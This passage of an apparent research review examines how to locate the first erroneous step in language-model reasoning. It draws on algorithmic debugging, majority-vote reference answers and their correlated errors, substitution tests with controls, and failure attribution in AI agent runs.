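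*TRUST* (2026), a framework for decentralised AI services, applies the rule to graphs of reasoning steps. It classifies each step only after classifying the steps that feed into it. A failed step is labelled "Invalid_Root" if its inputs are valid and "Invalid_Cascade" if any input is invalid. *TRUST* treats an "Invalid_Cascade" failure as inherited and assumes that fixing the root will resolve it.

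That assumption fails when a step has both a wrong input and a new mistake, as when the model adds 36 and 24 and gets 70. The rule treats the 70 as an inherited error, but correcting the notebooks to 20 would not fix the addition. Catching the new mistake requires checking whether the answer follows from the inputs the model actually used.

Mukherjee and colleagues do this by consulting the graph last. A language model first checks the step in isolation for a mathematical error, then checks whether the step is consistent with its premises. A step counts as an accumulation error only if it passes both checks but has a wrong premise. The same approach would expose the second mistake in the rectangle problem, because (3, 0) does not follow from a fold along x = 3.

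Parallel branches also cause mistakes in practice. *AgentEval* (2026) traces failures through graphs of the steps that AI agents take to complete tasks. It named the wrong root cause in 28% of cases. In 41% of those mistakes, or about 11% of all cases, separate failures met at a single step. In another 33% of the mistakes, the true cause was at least three steps back. The rest occurred because steps were scored on a scale and the true cause scored just above the cut-off for failure.

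The rule depends on an accurate graph, since a missing link can make an error carried over from an earlier sub-answer look like a new one. Liu and colleagues warn that a single wrong link is especially harmful where branches join, as they do at the total in the shopping problem.

### Algorithmic debugging

The graph-based rule is decades older than language models. Ehud Shapiro developed it to find bugs in programs written in logic programming languages such as Prolog, and called the method algorithmic debugging. He presented it at a programming languages conference in *Algorithmic Program Diagnosis* (1982), and MIT Press published his Yale thesis as *Algorithmic program debugging* (1983). Other researchers later adapted the method to most kinds of programming language.

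*A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva, 2017) describes how algorithmic debugging finds an error in a program. When a program gives a wrong result, the debugger repeats the computation and records it as a tree. Each node holds one part of the computation and its result, and the nodes directly below it hold the smaller computations it relied on. The debugger then asks someone who knows what the program should do, usually the programmer, whether particular results are right. It looks for a "buggy node", which has a wrong result even though the results of all the nodes directly below it are right.

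*Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)* (Insa and Silva, 2011) gives the example of a program that should sort the list [1, 3] in ascending order but returns [3, 1]. The program first sorts everything after the first number, then inserts that number where it belongs. The programmer confirms that sorting [3] correctly gives [3]. Inserting 1 into [3] gives [3, 1], which is wrong, but the smaller step it depends on, inserting 1 into an empty list, is right. Without reading the code, the programmer can conclude that the bug must be in the rule for inserting a number into a non-empty list. That rule has a comparison the wrong way round.

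The same scheme works for sub-questions if each one is treated as a computation that uses the answers to the sub-questions it depends on. The total of 60 is wrong, but it depends on the notebook cost, which is also wrong. The notebook cost depends only on the text of the problem, so the notebook cost is the buggy node.

The simplest way to search the tree is single stepping, which Shapiro also proposed. The debugger checks a node only after checking everything below it, so the first node found to have a wrong result is buggy. The FFS amounts to the same search when each sub-question is numbered after the ones it depends on.

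Shapiro's faster strategy, divide-and-query, asks about a node whose branch contains as close to half of the remaining nodes as possible. The debugger discards that branch if the result is right and keeps only that branch if it is wrong, so either answer removes a large part of the tree.

*A Survey on Algorithmic Debugging Strategies* (Silva, 2011) works through an example with 27 nodes. The program adds 1 and 2, squares the sum in three different ways, and checks that the results match. Two methods give 9, but the third gives 8. In divide-and-query, the first question is about the second method. Its 9 is right, which rules out nine nodes. The next question is about the third method. Its 8 is wrong, so only the nine nodes in its branch remain. Four more questions, for a total of six, lead to a function that adds two numbers instead of multiplying them. Single stepping takes 19 questions.

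The advantage of divide-and-query over single stepping depends on the size of the tree. Insa and Silva tested the strategies on 28 programs, placing a simulated bug at each node in turn. On average, divide-and-query asked about 14.58% of the nodes, and single stepping asked about 51.19%. On the largest tree, with 4,619 nodes, divide-and-query needed about 13 questions instead of 2,300. On the smallest, with five nodes, it asked about 47% of the nodes, compared with 56% for single stepping.

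TRACE's problems have about four to six sub-questions each, near the small end of this range. The saving would matter even less there because every run already answers all the sub-questions, and a program can compare those answers with the majority answers using very little computation. Divide-and-query would be more useful for a long solution in which an expert has to judge each answer.

Discarding a branch can also discard mistakes that cancel out. In the run with pens at 32 and notebooks at 24, a debugger that checked the total would find that 56 is right and drop both prices. It would then find the wrong discount, which is the error that explains the final answer. Here the search does better than the FFS, which returns the pens, but it misses both pricing mistakes.

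Finding a buggy node doesn't guarantee that it caused the failure. Silva describes a tree with two buggy nodes in which the debugger may report one when the other caused the wrong result. According to Caballero and colleagues, a debugger usually finds one bug at a time, and the programmer fixes it and reruns the program to see whether an error remains.

Some debuggers accept a third answer besides right and wrong. A programmer can call a question "inadmissible" if its inputs should never have occurred, and the debugger will then search for the step that produced them. Q6 in the rectangle problem could be called inadmissible. It asks for the slope of the line through D and E, but the model had put both points at (3, 1), and a single point does not determine a line. "Undefined" is therefore a reasonable answer, but calling the question inadmissible would direct the search to the step that produced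 E.

The method requires someone who can answer the questions. Caballero and colleagues mention a debugger that presented a programmer with a question more than 1,400 lines long, and report that algorithmic debugging had not yet moved from universities into industry.

Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2*, use a language model in place of the programmer. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule. The model writes its proposed rule as a Prolog program. If the program fails on the examples, the model looks through a record of the computation for a step with valid premises and an invalid conclusion, then revises that part of the rule. With this method, GPT-5.5 solved 98.33% of the public evaluation puzzles within two attempts, and Gemini 3 Flash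 solved 56.67%.

A language model can misjudge a step, so the search is no longer guaranteed to find a real bug. Qiu and colleagues partly compensate by running several searches in parallel and testing each revised program on the example grids. However, their scores count solved puzzles, and a model can solve a puzzle even after identifying the wrong step as the bug.

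## What are the sub-answers checked against?

Every method for finding the first wrong sub-answer assumes that the reference answers are right. A wrong reference answer can make a correct sub-answer look wrong, or hide a wrong sub-answer that matches it. Reference answers come from three main sources.

| Source | Main cost | How it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experts write an answer to each sub-question | Hours of skilled work | Ambiguous questions, mistakes that reviewers miss |
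| People take the answers from an existing solution | Checking the split | Answers that fit only the route the solution took |
| A program uses the answer most runs gave | Computing time | Mistakes that most runs share |

Expert answers take a lot of work to produce because several people usually have to agree on them. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had annotators write 3,466 questions about what an image or video implies, each with a reference answer. After three rounds of review, 522 questions remained. Reviewers rejected about two-thirds in the first round, mostly because the answer was visible in the image or video or because they could not agree on an answer. Twenty people then answered the remaining questions and scored 93.1%. Some of the other 6.9% may reflect mistakes in the reference answers, but we can't tell how much from the score.

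Starting from an existing solution saves some of this work. For CFE-Bench, which uses instructors' solutions, Gao and colleagues needed 17 experts and 945 hours to produce 449 problems. That is about two hours per problem, or 11 minutes per unit of a solution. The 945 hours include time spent on problems the experts later rejected, but not the instructors' time writing the solutions.

Imani and colleagues check the answers to TRACE's sub-questions against the majority answer, which does not require experts. They take the correct final answers from the benchmarks, but their definition also allows the majority answer to be used when a correct final answer is missing. Majority voting would then determine both which runs failed and where they went wrong.

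### When is the most common answer right?

The right answer can win a vote with fewer than half of the runs, as long as no single wrong answer is more common. Suppose a model answers a sub-question correctly in 40% of runs. The table shows how often the vote would be right if the other 60% all gave the same wrong value, or if they were spread evenly over six wrong values. It assumes the runs are independent and ties are broken at random.

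| Number of runs | One shared wrong value | Six wrong values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 32% | 60% |
| 25 | 15% | 95% |

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, in general, as the number of runs grows, the vote settles on the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is right. More runs therefore help when that answer is right and hurt when it is wrong.

They also analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 mathematics problems. The vote was right on 45% of the problems, although the model solved only 20% of them in more than half of its attempts. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems where at least half of the attempts were wrong, but the wrong answers varied so much that the right answer was still the most common. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, so the vote also missed many correct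 answers. The vote's accuracy improved little after about 64 attempts.

When wrong answers are scattered, a vote across runs can be right even if most of the runs are wrong. TRACE's yes-or-no sub-questions lack this protection because each has only one wrong answer, so the vote is right only if more than half of the runs are.

When models reason before answering, their wrong answers are also more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, using eight runs per problem on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. For the smaller model on mathematics problems, it rose from 38% to 51%.

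Reasoning also made the models right more often. On average, the share of problems that fewer than half of the runs got right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled out in the accuracy of the vote. But the concentration of errors may matter more to someone debugging a model, because they are interested in the problems the model still gets wrong.

Strong agreement between runs doesn't guarantee a correct reference either. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) ran two small models 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting slightly raised average accuracy, but on 56.6% of the questions for the first model and 65.7% for the second, the vote was less likely to be right than a single run. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the majority answer was right only 52.5% of the time for the first model and 28.6% for the second.

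Those models were weak on this material, and each question had only four options. But Althoubi also cites a study that used the same questions with GPT-4.1, one of the models in TRACE. When more than 80% of GPT-4.1's runs agreed on an answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. This figure is rough because the runs came from students who had not recorded the exact model version.

All these results concern answers to whole questions, and sub-questions are usually easier. Gao and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on the individual units of problems that it had failed to solve. Given the correct answers to the earlier units, it answered most units correctly about 80% to 90% of the time. A vote should do well if the errors are scattered across units, but an average of 85% could also mean that the model gets most units right every time and a few wrong every time, and the vote would always fail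 on those few.

### Would a vote between different models be safer?

A vote among several models might remove a mistake that one model repeats, but only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

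Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Kim and colleagues found that using one strong model's answers as the reference overrated weaker models, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when the reference was wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports a more extreme case from a 2026 benchmark. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote between 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the correct answer often lost the vote.

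Models may also fail for similar reasons. In a visual reasoning study, Guo and colleagues examined 503 tasks that five or more models failed. On the median task, 80% of the failing models failed for the same cause, such as misjudging whether an object would fit in a space. However, Claude Opus 5 assigned the causes from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, without seeing the model's reasoning. Similar wrong answers to one question would therefore probably get the same label even if different errors had produced them. Two models can also fail for the same cause but give different answers, in which case they would not vote for the same wrong answer.

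Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why choosing models from different families may not help much. They had 15 models judge whether statements were true. If two models wrongly accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the share of false statements that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

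Suppose two models each accept 30% of false statements. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false statements that both accept from 16.6% to 14.5%. Halving each model's error rate instead, and leaving the correlation at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%.

The measurements fit this pattern. With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models in a different-family pair accepted 8.9% of false statements, barely less than the 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. A more accurate voter is therefore likely to improve a reference more than one that is merely different.

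### Two wrong references in TRACE

Two of TRACE's examples contain a wrong majority answer. In the first, a line from point D touches a circle with centre O at point C, and the problem asks for angle A. The table leaves out two sub-questions that establish that this line is perpendicular to the radius OC. The correct values assume that D, O and A lie on one line.

| | Question | Majority answer | Answer in this run | Correct value |
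|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Angle D | 40° | 40° | 40° |
| Q4 | Angle COD | 50° | 50° | 50° |
| Q5 | Angle AOC | 80° | 130° | 130° |
| Main | Angle A | 25° | 65° | 25° |

Imani and colleagues report Q5 as the first failure and explain that angle A is half of angle AOC. But half of 80° is 40°, not the 25° they mark as correct.

If D, O and A lie on one line, angles AOC and COD add up to 180°, so AOC is 130°. OA and OC are both radii, so the other two angles of triangle AOC are equal. Each is (180° − 130°)/2 = 25°, which matches the correct final answer. So the run was right at Q5 and failed only at the last step, where it halved 130°. With a correct reference, the formula would have found no wrong sub-answer in this run.

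The second example is a problem about a triangle ABC. E is the midpoint of AC, D divides BC in the ratio 2 to 3, and the lines AD and BE cross at O. The area of AOE is 1 more than the area of BOD, and the goal is to find the area of ABC.

Let S be that area. ABE is half of the triangle and ABD is two-fifths of it. Both contain the smaller triangle ABO, so removing it from each leaves their difference unchanged:

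AOE − BOD = ABE − ABD = S/2 − 2S/5 = S/10.

This difference is 1, so S is 10, ABE is 5 and ABD is 4. The majority got all three right. But one sub-question was to find the ratio of AOE to BOD, and the majority answered 5/4, which is the ratio of ABE to ABD. The correct ratio is 15/8. The point O divides BE in the ratio 4 to 3, so ABO has an area of 20/7, and subtracting this from 5 and 4 gives 15/7 for AOE and 8/7 for BOD.

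The majority answers also contradict each other. If the ratio were 5/4 and the difference 1, AOE would have an area of 5, the same as ABE, which is impossible because AOE is only part of ABE.

The run in this example answered 4, which is also wrong, so the FFS marked a real mistake. But a run that answered 15/8 and made a mistake later would have had the same FFS.

Both problems can be solved without the wrong value. In the circle problem, angle A is half of angle COD, and in the triangle problem, the areas of ABE and ABD are enough. This may explain how most runs reached the right final answer despite a wrong sub-answer. If so, taking the vote only among runs with correct final answers would not have removed either mistake. Only four of the paper's worked examples show majority answers, and two of those contain an error, but four examples are too few to estimate how often a reference is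 wrong.

### Why separate votes can contradict each other

Contradictions can arise even when every run is consistent with itself. Suppose three runs of the shopping problem give these answers:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pens | 36 | 36 | 40 | 36 |
| Notebooks | 20 | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 56 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Discount | 5.60 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Final answer | 50.40 | 54 | 54 | 54 |

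Every run adds correctly, but the majority answers are 36 and 20, with a total of 60, because Runs 2 and 3 made different mistakes that led to the same wrong total. Run 1 is right throughout but disagrees with the majority from the total onwards. If the correct final answer is known, Run 1 has no FFS but appears to contain a silent error. If the final answer also comes from the majority, Run 1 counts as a failure even though it is the only correct run, and its correct total is marked as the FFS.

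Philosophers and legal scholars know this problem from courts. Suppose a defendant is liable only if two conditions hold. One judge thinks both hold, another accepts only the first, and a third accepts only the second. A majority accepts each condition, but two of the three judges reject liability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes two ways to decide such a case, which can give opposite results. The court can vote on each condition and derive the verdict, or vote on the verdict directly.

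The first procedure suggests a fix for sub-questions, which is to vote only on those that depend only on the problem and calculate the rest. In the example, the checker would add the majority prices and get the correct total of 56. But a wrong majority on an early question would spread through the whole reference. The checker could instead use one complete run as the reference, which would avoid contradictions between runs but keep that run's mistakes.

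Contradictions can also reveal errors without an expert. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error. Among the false statements that both models accepted in their written answers, this test caught 30% to 78%. It missed those where the models also rejected the true statement, because such answers are wrong but consistent.

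The same limit applies to majority answers. A check that the sub-answers fit together would catch the 80° in the circle and the 5/4 in the triangle, but not a mistaken majority count of six notebooks if everything else was calculated correctly.

### Recognising equivalent answers

Even a correct reference is useful only if the checker can detect when a sub-answer matches it. One CFE-Bench problem has the answer L√(m/M), which a model might also write as L√m/√M. Gao and colleagues tested three ways of comparing answers, using 305 responses from Gemini 3 Flash that experts had marked as right or wrong. In the first, a small GPT model extracted the value of each requested quantity and compared it with the reference value. In the other two, the model compared the whole response with a reference, which was the reference values in one and the instructor's full solution in the other.

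| Comparison | Agreement with experts | Wrong responses accepted | Right responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted values with reference values | 98.0% | 1.25 | 4.75 |
| Whole response with reference values | 96.7% | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Whole response with full solution | 89.7% | 20.5 | 11 |

The last two columns show the average number of responses out of 305. Comparing whole solutions caused the most mistakes in both directions. Gao and colleagues suggest that many correct steps and fluent explanations in a response can lead the judge to miss a wrong final value.

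This test covered only final answers. Sub-answers may be easier to compare, but a run has several of them, so small error rates add up. If each comparison independently had a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong comparison would be 11% in a run with six sub-questions and 20% in a run with eleven.

Accepting a wrong sub-answer moves the reported failure later or hides it, and rejecting a correct one can create a first failure where there was none. Extracting values gave the best overall agreement, but it rejected more correct responses than comparing the whole response with the reference values did, so it may not be the best method for finding the first error.

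Matching also affects which answer wins a vote. Suppose the right answer is one half, and 20% of runs give 0.5, 20% give 1/2, and 30% give the same wrong value. If the program treats 0.5 and 1/2 as different answers, the wrong value wins. Althoubi encountered a similar problem on a test with four options per question. One model appeared to give 20 distinct answers until he excluded the responses that his program could not match to an option.

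### Correct solutions that take another route

A solver can also reach the right final answer without producing the expected intermediate values. In the shopping problem, a model might take 10% off each group of items first. The pens then cost 32.40 dollars and the notebooks 18 dollars, for a total of 50.40. This solution is correct, but a checker that searched it for the expected values 36, 20, 56 and 5.60 would find none of them.

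Asking sub-questions partly avoids this problem, because the model has to answer each one whichever route it would have chosen. A model asked for the total before the discount can still work out 56. But each sub-question has to identify a single quantity. "What do the pens cost?" could mean the price before or after the discount, so both 36 and 32.40 are reasonable answers.

A majority vote makes that ambiguity look like an error. Suppose three runs give the price of the pens before the discount, 36, and two give the price after it, 32.40, so the majority answer is 36. One of those two runs then adds 32.40 and 18 and gets 51.40 instead of 50.40. Its only mistake is in the addition, but its FFS is the price of the pens, because 32.40 differs from the majority answer.

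## Did the first wrong sub-answer cause the wrong final answer?

Even with perfect reference answers, the first wrong sub-answer may not have caused the wrong final answer. The model may correct the mistake later, ignore it, or make another mistake that would have made the final answer wrong anyway. A substitution test can show whether correcting the first wrong sub-answer would have fixed the final answer.

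### The substitution test

The checker keeps every answer before the suspected error, puts the correct sub-answer in place of the wrong one, and deletes everything after it. The model then answers the remaining questions several times. As a control, the checker does the same with the wrong sub-answer left in. The effect of the correction is the difference between the two success rates:

effect = (share of correct final answers with the correction) − (share of correct final answers without it).

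In the first run of the shopping problem, the model priced the notebooks at 24 dollars. Suppose the checker replaces the 24 with 20, and all five reruns end at the correct 50.40. With the 24 left in, four of five reruns end at 54, but in the fifth the model recounts the notebooks while working out the total and gets 50.40. Replacing the 24 raises the share of correct answers from 20% to 100%, an effect of 80 percentage points, which is good evidence that the 24 caused the failure.

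The control is necessary because a rerun can succeed without any correction. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, studied 62 failed runs by AI agents doing simulated office work for an online shop, such as issuing refunds. They kept only failures that an agent usually repeated. Yet when they restarted these runs from a random step and left the agent's own action unchanged, 27.7% of the restarts succeeded. Without a control, a checker would credit such successes to the correction.

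The problem is worst for early steps, because restarting early gives the model another chance at everything that follows. Suppose a model correctly prices the pens at 36 dollars but later gives the discount as 5 dollars, a mistake it makes in one run out of five. If the checker restarts the run just after the pens are priced, 80% of the reruns will succeed. The price of the pens might then seem to matter, even though it was correct. With the control, both rates are 80% and the effect is zero. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same problem in agents and proposes another remedy, blaming the latest step at which a fresh attempt still clearly changes the outcome, which in this example is the discount.

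Five reruns are enough to detect only large effects. Suppose four of five succeed with the correction and one of five succeeds without it. Even if the correction made no difference, the five successes would split at least this heavily in its favour about 10% of the time by chance.

The effect can also be negative, meaning that correcting the first wrong sub-answer makes success less likely. In the earlier run with pens at 32 dollars, notebooks at 24 and a wrong discount, the FFS was the price of the pens. If the checker corrects only that price, the total becomes 60 and the final answer 54. If the checker leaves the price unchanged, the total stays at the correct 56, and a rerun will succeed whenever the model gets the discount right.

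A wrong reference answer may also produce an effect of zero. In the TRACE problem about a circle, for example, replacing the run's correct 130° with the majority's wrong 80° would still lead to a wrong final answer if the model halved the new value as it had halved the old one.

### Runs with two errors

The test can also miss real errors when a run contains more than one. Suppose the model prices the pens at 39 dollars and the notebooks at 24, and makes no other mistakes.

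| Correction | Pens | Notebooks | Total | Discount | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 24 | 63 | 6.30 | 56.70 |
| Pens only | 36 | 24 | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Notebooks only | 39 | 20 | 59 | 5.90 | 53.10 |
| Both | 36 | 20 | 56 | 5.60 | 50.40 |

Correcting either price alone has an effect of zero because the final answer stays wrong, but correcting both makes it right. An effect of zero therefore doesn't prove that a wrong sub-answer was harmless. The checker can handle such cases by keeping each correction in place while adding the next, until the final answer is right.

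Replacing the total of 63 with 56 would also fix the run, because the correct total corrects for both wrong prices. Later sub-answers generally contain more of the solution, and the last one may nearly reveal the final answer. A large effect shows that correcting that sub-answer is enough to fix the run, but not that the model made its mistake there. To find the mistake, the checker also needs the dependency graph, which shows that the total had wrong inputs.

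Errors can also combine in the opposite way. Suppose the question is only whether 55 dollars is enough for everything. The correct answer is yes, but with both prices wrong, the model gets a total of 56.70 and answers no. Correcting either price brings the total below 55 dollars and changes the answer to yes. Each correction therefore has an effect of 100 points, and adding the two effects would count the same failure twice.

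For failures like this, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The checker corrects the errors one at a time, records how much each correction adds, and averages each error's contribution over every possible order. If the problem is to find the exact price, only the second correction adds points, and it adds 100. If the problem is to decide whether 55 dollars is enough, the first correction adds all 100 points. This is true whichever error is corrected first, so each error averages 50 points in both cases.

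Shah tested the method on a simulated process that failed only when two particular steps both went wrong. The method divided a total effect of 0.91 among three steps, assigning 0.44 and 0.45 to those two and almost nothing to the third. Ten errors can be corrected in more than a thousand combinations, each of which needs several reruns, so Shah samples some of the possible correction orders at random.

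Researchers can also plant an error instead of correcting one. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) inserts faults into the work of agents that look up information in several steps, then reruns the later steps. Some runs recover and others end in a wrong answer. Planting an error tests whether it is enough to make the answer wrong, while correcting one tests whether the answer would have been right without it. In the table above, either wrong price is enough to make the final answer wrong, so correcting only one doesn't fix it.

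### How much do earlier errors affect later answers?

A substitution test examines one sub-answer in one run. Three benchmarks from 2026 make related comparisons across many problems by giving models correct intermediate answers and measuring how much the models improve.

In *Omanic*, Gu and colleagues tested models on 967 four-step questions, giving them either the correct answers to earlier sub-questions or the models' own. When the models answered directly, without writing out their reasoning, they got step 4 wrong 33.0% of the time with their own earlier answers. Giving them the correct ones lowered this error rate by only 4.7 points, or about a seventh.

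The fourth sub-question was the hardest for every model. GPT-5.4, for example, answered each of the first three correctly 85% to 87% of the time, but the fourth only 66% of the time. With written reasoning, it scored 93% to 96% on the first three and 80% on the fourth.

Models must often get step 4 right despite an earlier mistake, because such mistakes are too common to have so small an effect otherwise. If GPT-5.4's direct answers are typical and its mistakes are independent, about 37% of questions would have a mistake in the first three steps. If any such mistake always made step 4 wrong, the error rate there would rise from 28.3% to about 55%, but it rises only to 33.0%. The multiple-choice format probably helps models recover, because the options can give away an earlier answer, as they do in the *Candida* question.

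Gu and colleagues also found many failures that a substitution test could not explain, because there was no wrong sub-answer to replace. Even when models could answer all four sub-questions, they answered only about 60% of the full questions correctly without written reasoning. Written reasoning raised this figure by 21.9 points, but it did not help when the models got three of the four sub-questions wrong.

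In *ChemArgus*, Guo and colleagues tested nine models on chemistry problems under three conditions. The model either received the whole problem at once, answered the sub-questions one at a time, seeing its own earlier answers, or answered each sub-question separately, given the correct result of the previous one. The scores below are percentages of the available marks.

| Model and input | Whole problem | Own earlier answers | Correct preceding result |
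|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, images | 53.8 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, images | 48.5 | 58.5 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, images | 23.2 | 28.8 | 30.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, text descriptions of images | 61.5 | 61.7 | 61.7 |

The paper is inconsistent about what the gaps between these scores measure, so it is safer to define each gap by what changes. Moving from the whole problem to sub-questions with the model's own earlier answers changes only the presentation, and it raised Claude Opus 5's score with images by 5.6 points. Replacing those answers with the correct preceding result means the model no longer has to build on its own mistakes, so the further gain of 5.5 points is an estimate of how much carried errors lowered the score. Even with the correct preceding result, Claude Opus 5 lost 35.1 points.

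The 5.5-point gap due to carried errors is the largest across the benchmark's 25 combinations of model and input. The median gap is 1.2 points.

These gaps may understate the harm from carried errors because the condition that supplies the correct result also removes useful context. The paper's description of the method says the model is given only the result just before the current sub-question, although another passage says it is given all the preceding results. Under the first description, a model working out the total in the shopping problem would have the correct price of the notebooks but would have to calculate the price of the pens again. Any harm from this missing context reduces the measured gain.

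Gao and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in the CFE-Bench study. On the 196 problems Gemini 3 Flash had failed, it got about 80% to 90% of units right when given the correct earlier answers. They therefore conclude that individual steps are "not the primary bottleneck" and that the model mainly struggles to produce correct intermediate results and keep track of them over a long solution.

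They also gave the model the problem with one unit from the instructor's solution, either the question and its answer or the question alone, and ran each version eight times. The question alone helped little. Adding its answer helped much more, nearly as much as giving all the questions up to that point without their answers. Answers were most useful in the middle of a solution, where a step often combines several earlier results.

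This experiment resembles a substitution test, and the version that supplies only the question controls for any hint in its wording. But the researchers did not first check whether the model had got that unit wrong. The supplied answer may have corrected a mistake, or it may have replaced a step that the model could have got right, though perhaps not on every attempt.

### Why accurate steps can still produce wrong solutions

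An accuracy of 80% to 90% per step sounds high, but the chance of a mistake grows with every step. If a solution needs n steps, each has probability p of being right, and the steps are independent, then the chance that all of them are right is

pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | All 4 steps right | All 11 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 9% |
| 90% | 66% | 31% |
| 95% | 81% | 57% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% |

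Solutions in CFE-Bench average eleven units. If the model got each unit right 90% of the time, about 31% of eleven-unit solutions would contain no mistake. At 80% accuracy, about 9% would. The model would need to get about 94% of units right to complete half of the solutions without a mistake. Errors in individual units could therefore account for most of the failures, even though the model gets most units right.

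The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never recovers from one. If mistakes cluster in certain problems, more solutions will have none. Suppose a model gets every unit right in half of the problems and 80% of units right in the other half. It still averages 90%, but about 54% of its eleven-unit solutions would contain no mistakes, instead of 31%.

A better test of Gao and colleagues' conclusion would compare this prediction, problem by problem, with how often the model succeeds without help. If it succeeded much less often than its accuracy on the separate units predicts, something else would have to be going wrong, such as choosing the wrong steps. They do not make this comparison. Their results do suggest that Gemini 3 Flash usually has the knowledge it needs for a given step. But a model can have the knowledge for every step and still not carry out the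 steps reliably enough to finish a long problem.

### Do the three benchmarks disagree?

Part of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers tested.

| | Omanic | ChemArgus | CFE-Bench experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | General knowledge and some arithmetic | Chemistry | Mostly physics, mathematics and engineering |
| Models | Average of several models | Nine models | Gemini 3 Flash |
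| Length | Four steps | Varies | About eleven units |
| Problems | All | All | Only those the model had failed |
| Correct context | All earlier answers | Preceding result | All earlier units, or one unit |

In Omanic and ChemArgus, the difficulty of the current step mattered much more than errors carried over from earlier steps. At step 4 in Omanic, the error rate was 28.3% when models were given correct earlier answers, and using their own earlier answers instead added only 4.7 points. For Claude Opus 5 with images in ChemArgus, the corresponding figures were 35.1% and 5.5 points. The CFE-Bench experiments did not measure carried errors this way, because the model never had to rely on its own earlier answers. With correct context, its error rate was about 10% to 20% per unit, lower than in the other two benchmarks but still high enough to make many long solutions wrong.

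Errors are also more likely to carry over in longer problems. With 90% accuracy per step, 27% of runs would contain a mistake before the fourth step and 65% before the eleventh. How often an early mistake affects later steps also depends on the subject. Many CFE-Bench units substitute one formula into another, so a wrong formula will usually make the next result wrong too. In a multiple-choice question about facts, a model has a better chance of recovering from an early mistake.

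Gao and colleagues studied only failures, which left out the problems on which Gemini 3 Flash probably made the fewest mistakes. Its accuracy per unit on the whole benchmark is therefore probably higher than 80% to 90%. But they also gave it every earlier question and answer, including which laws and formulas to use. ChemArgus gives less help, so its scores are not directly comparable with theirs.

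The three benchmarks report averages, which can't show what caused a particular failure. If wrong earlier answers made some later answers wrong but happened to correct others, these effects would also partly cancel out in the average. Finding the cause of one failure requires rerunning it, as some researchers now do with AI agents.

### Decisive errors in AI agents

*Who&When*, a dataset from 2025, contains failed runs by groups of AI agents and labels the decisive step in each. This is the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. *ReCast* (2026) writes the same definition as a formula:

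t* = min { t : correcting action t and rerunning the rest leads to success }.

However, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that several methods adopt this definition but have a language model read the record and judge which correction would have worked, without rerunning anything. *Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark from 2026, creates failures with a known cause. Its software exactly replays the beginning of a successful run, inserts one error, and lets the run continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs, but the inserted errors may differ from those agents make on their own.

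The definition has the same weaknesses as a single substitution. In the shopping run with two wrong prices, the decisive step would be the total, even though the model added correctly, because it is the earliest step where one correction fixes the result. The definition also doesn't require a control, so an early step could count as decisive only because a later slip happened not to recur in the rerun.

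Canale and Soulis make a similar distinction between repairing a failure and finding its origin. An agent might skip the refund policy at step 5 and then issue the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund could rescue the run, although the failure began at step 5. Thirteen models each proposed one correction for each of the 62 failures, but for five failures no proposal worked. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes.

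A failure may also have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined 596 failed runs on customer-service tasks by checking, after each step, whether the remaining correct actions could still produce the desired result. A particular step made that result unreachable in only 66 runs (11%).

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's chance of success falls at the first mistake a reader notices. They took 47 failed attempts by an agent to fix software bugs and restarted the agent many times from different points in each attempt to estimate its chance of success before and after a step. In one attempt, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and its chance of success fell from 28% to zero.

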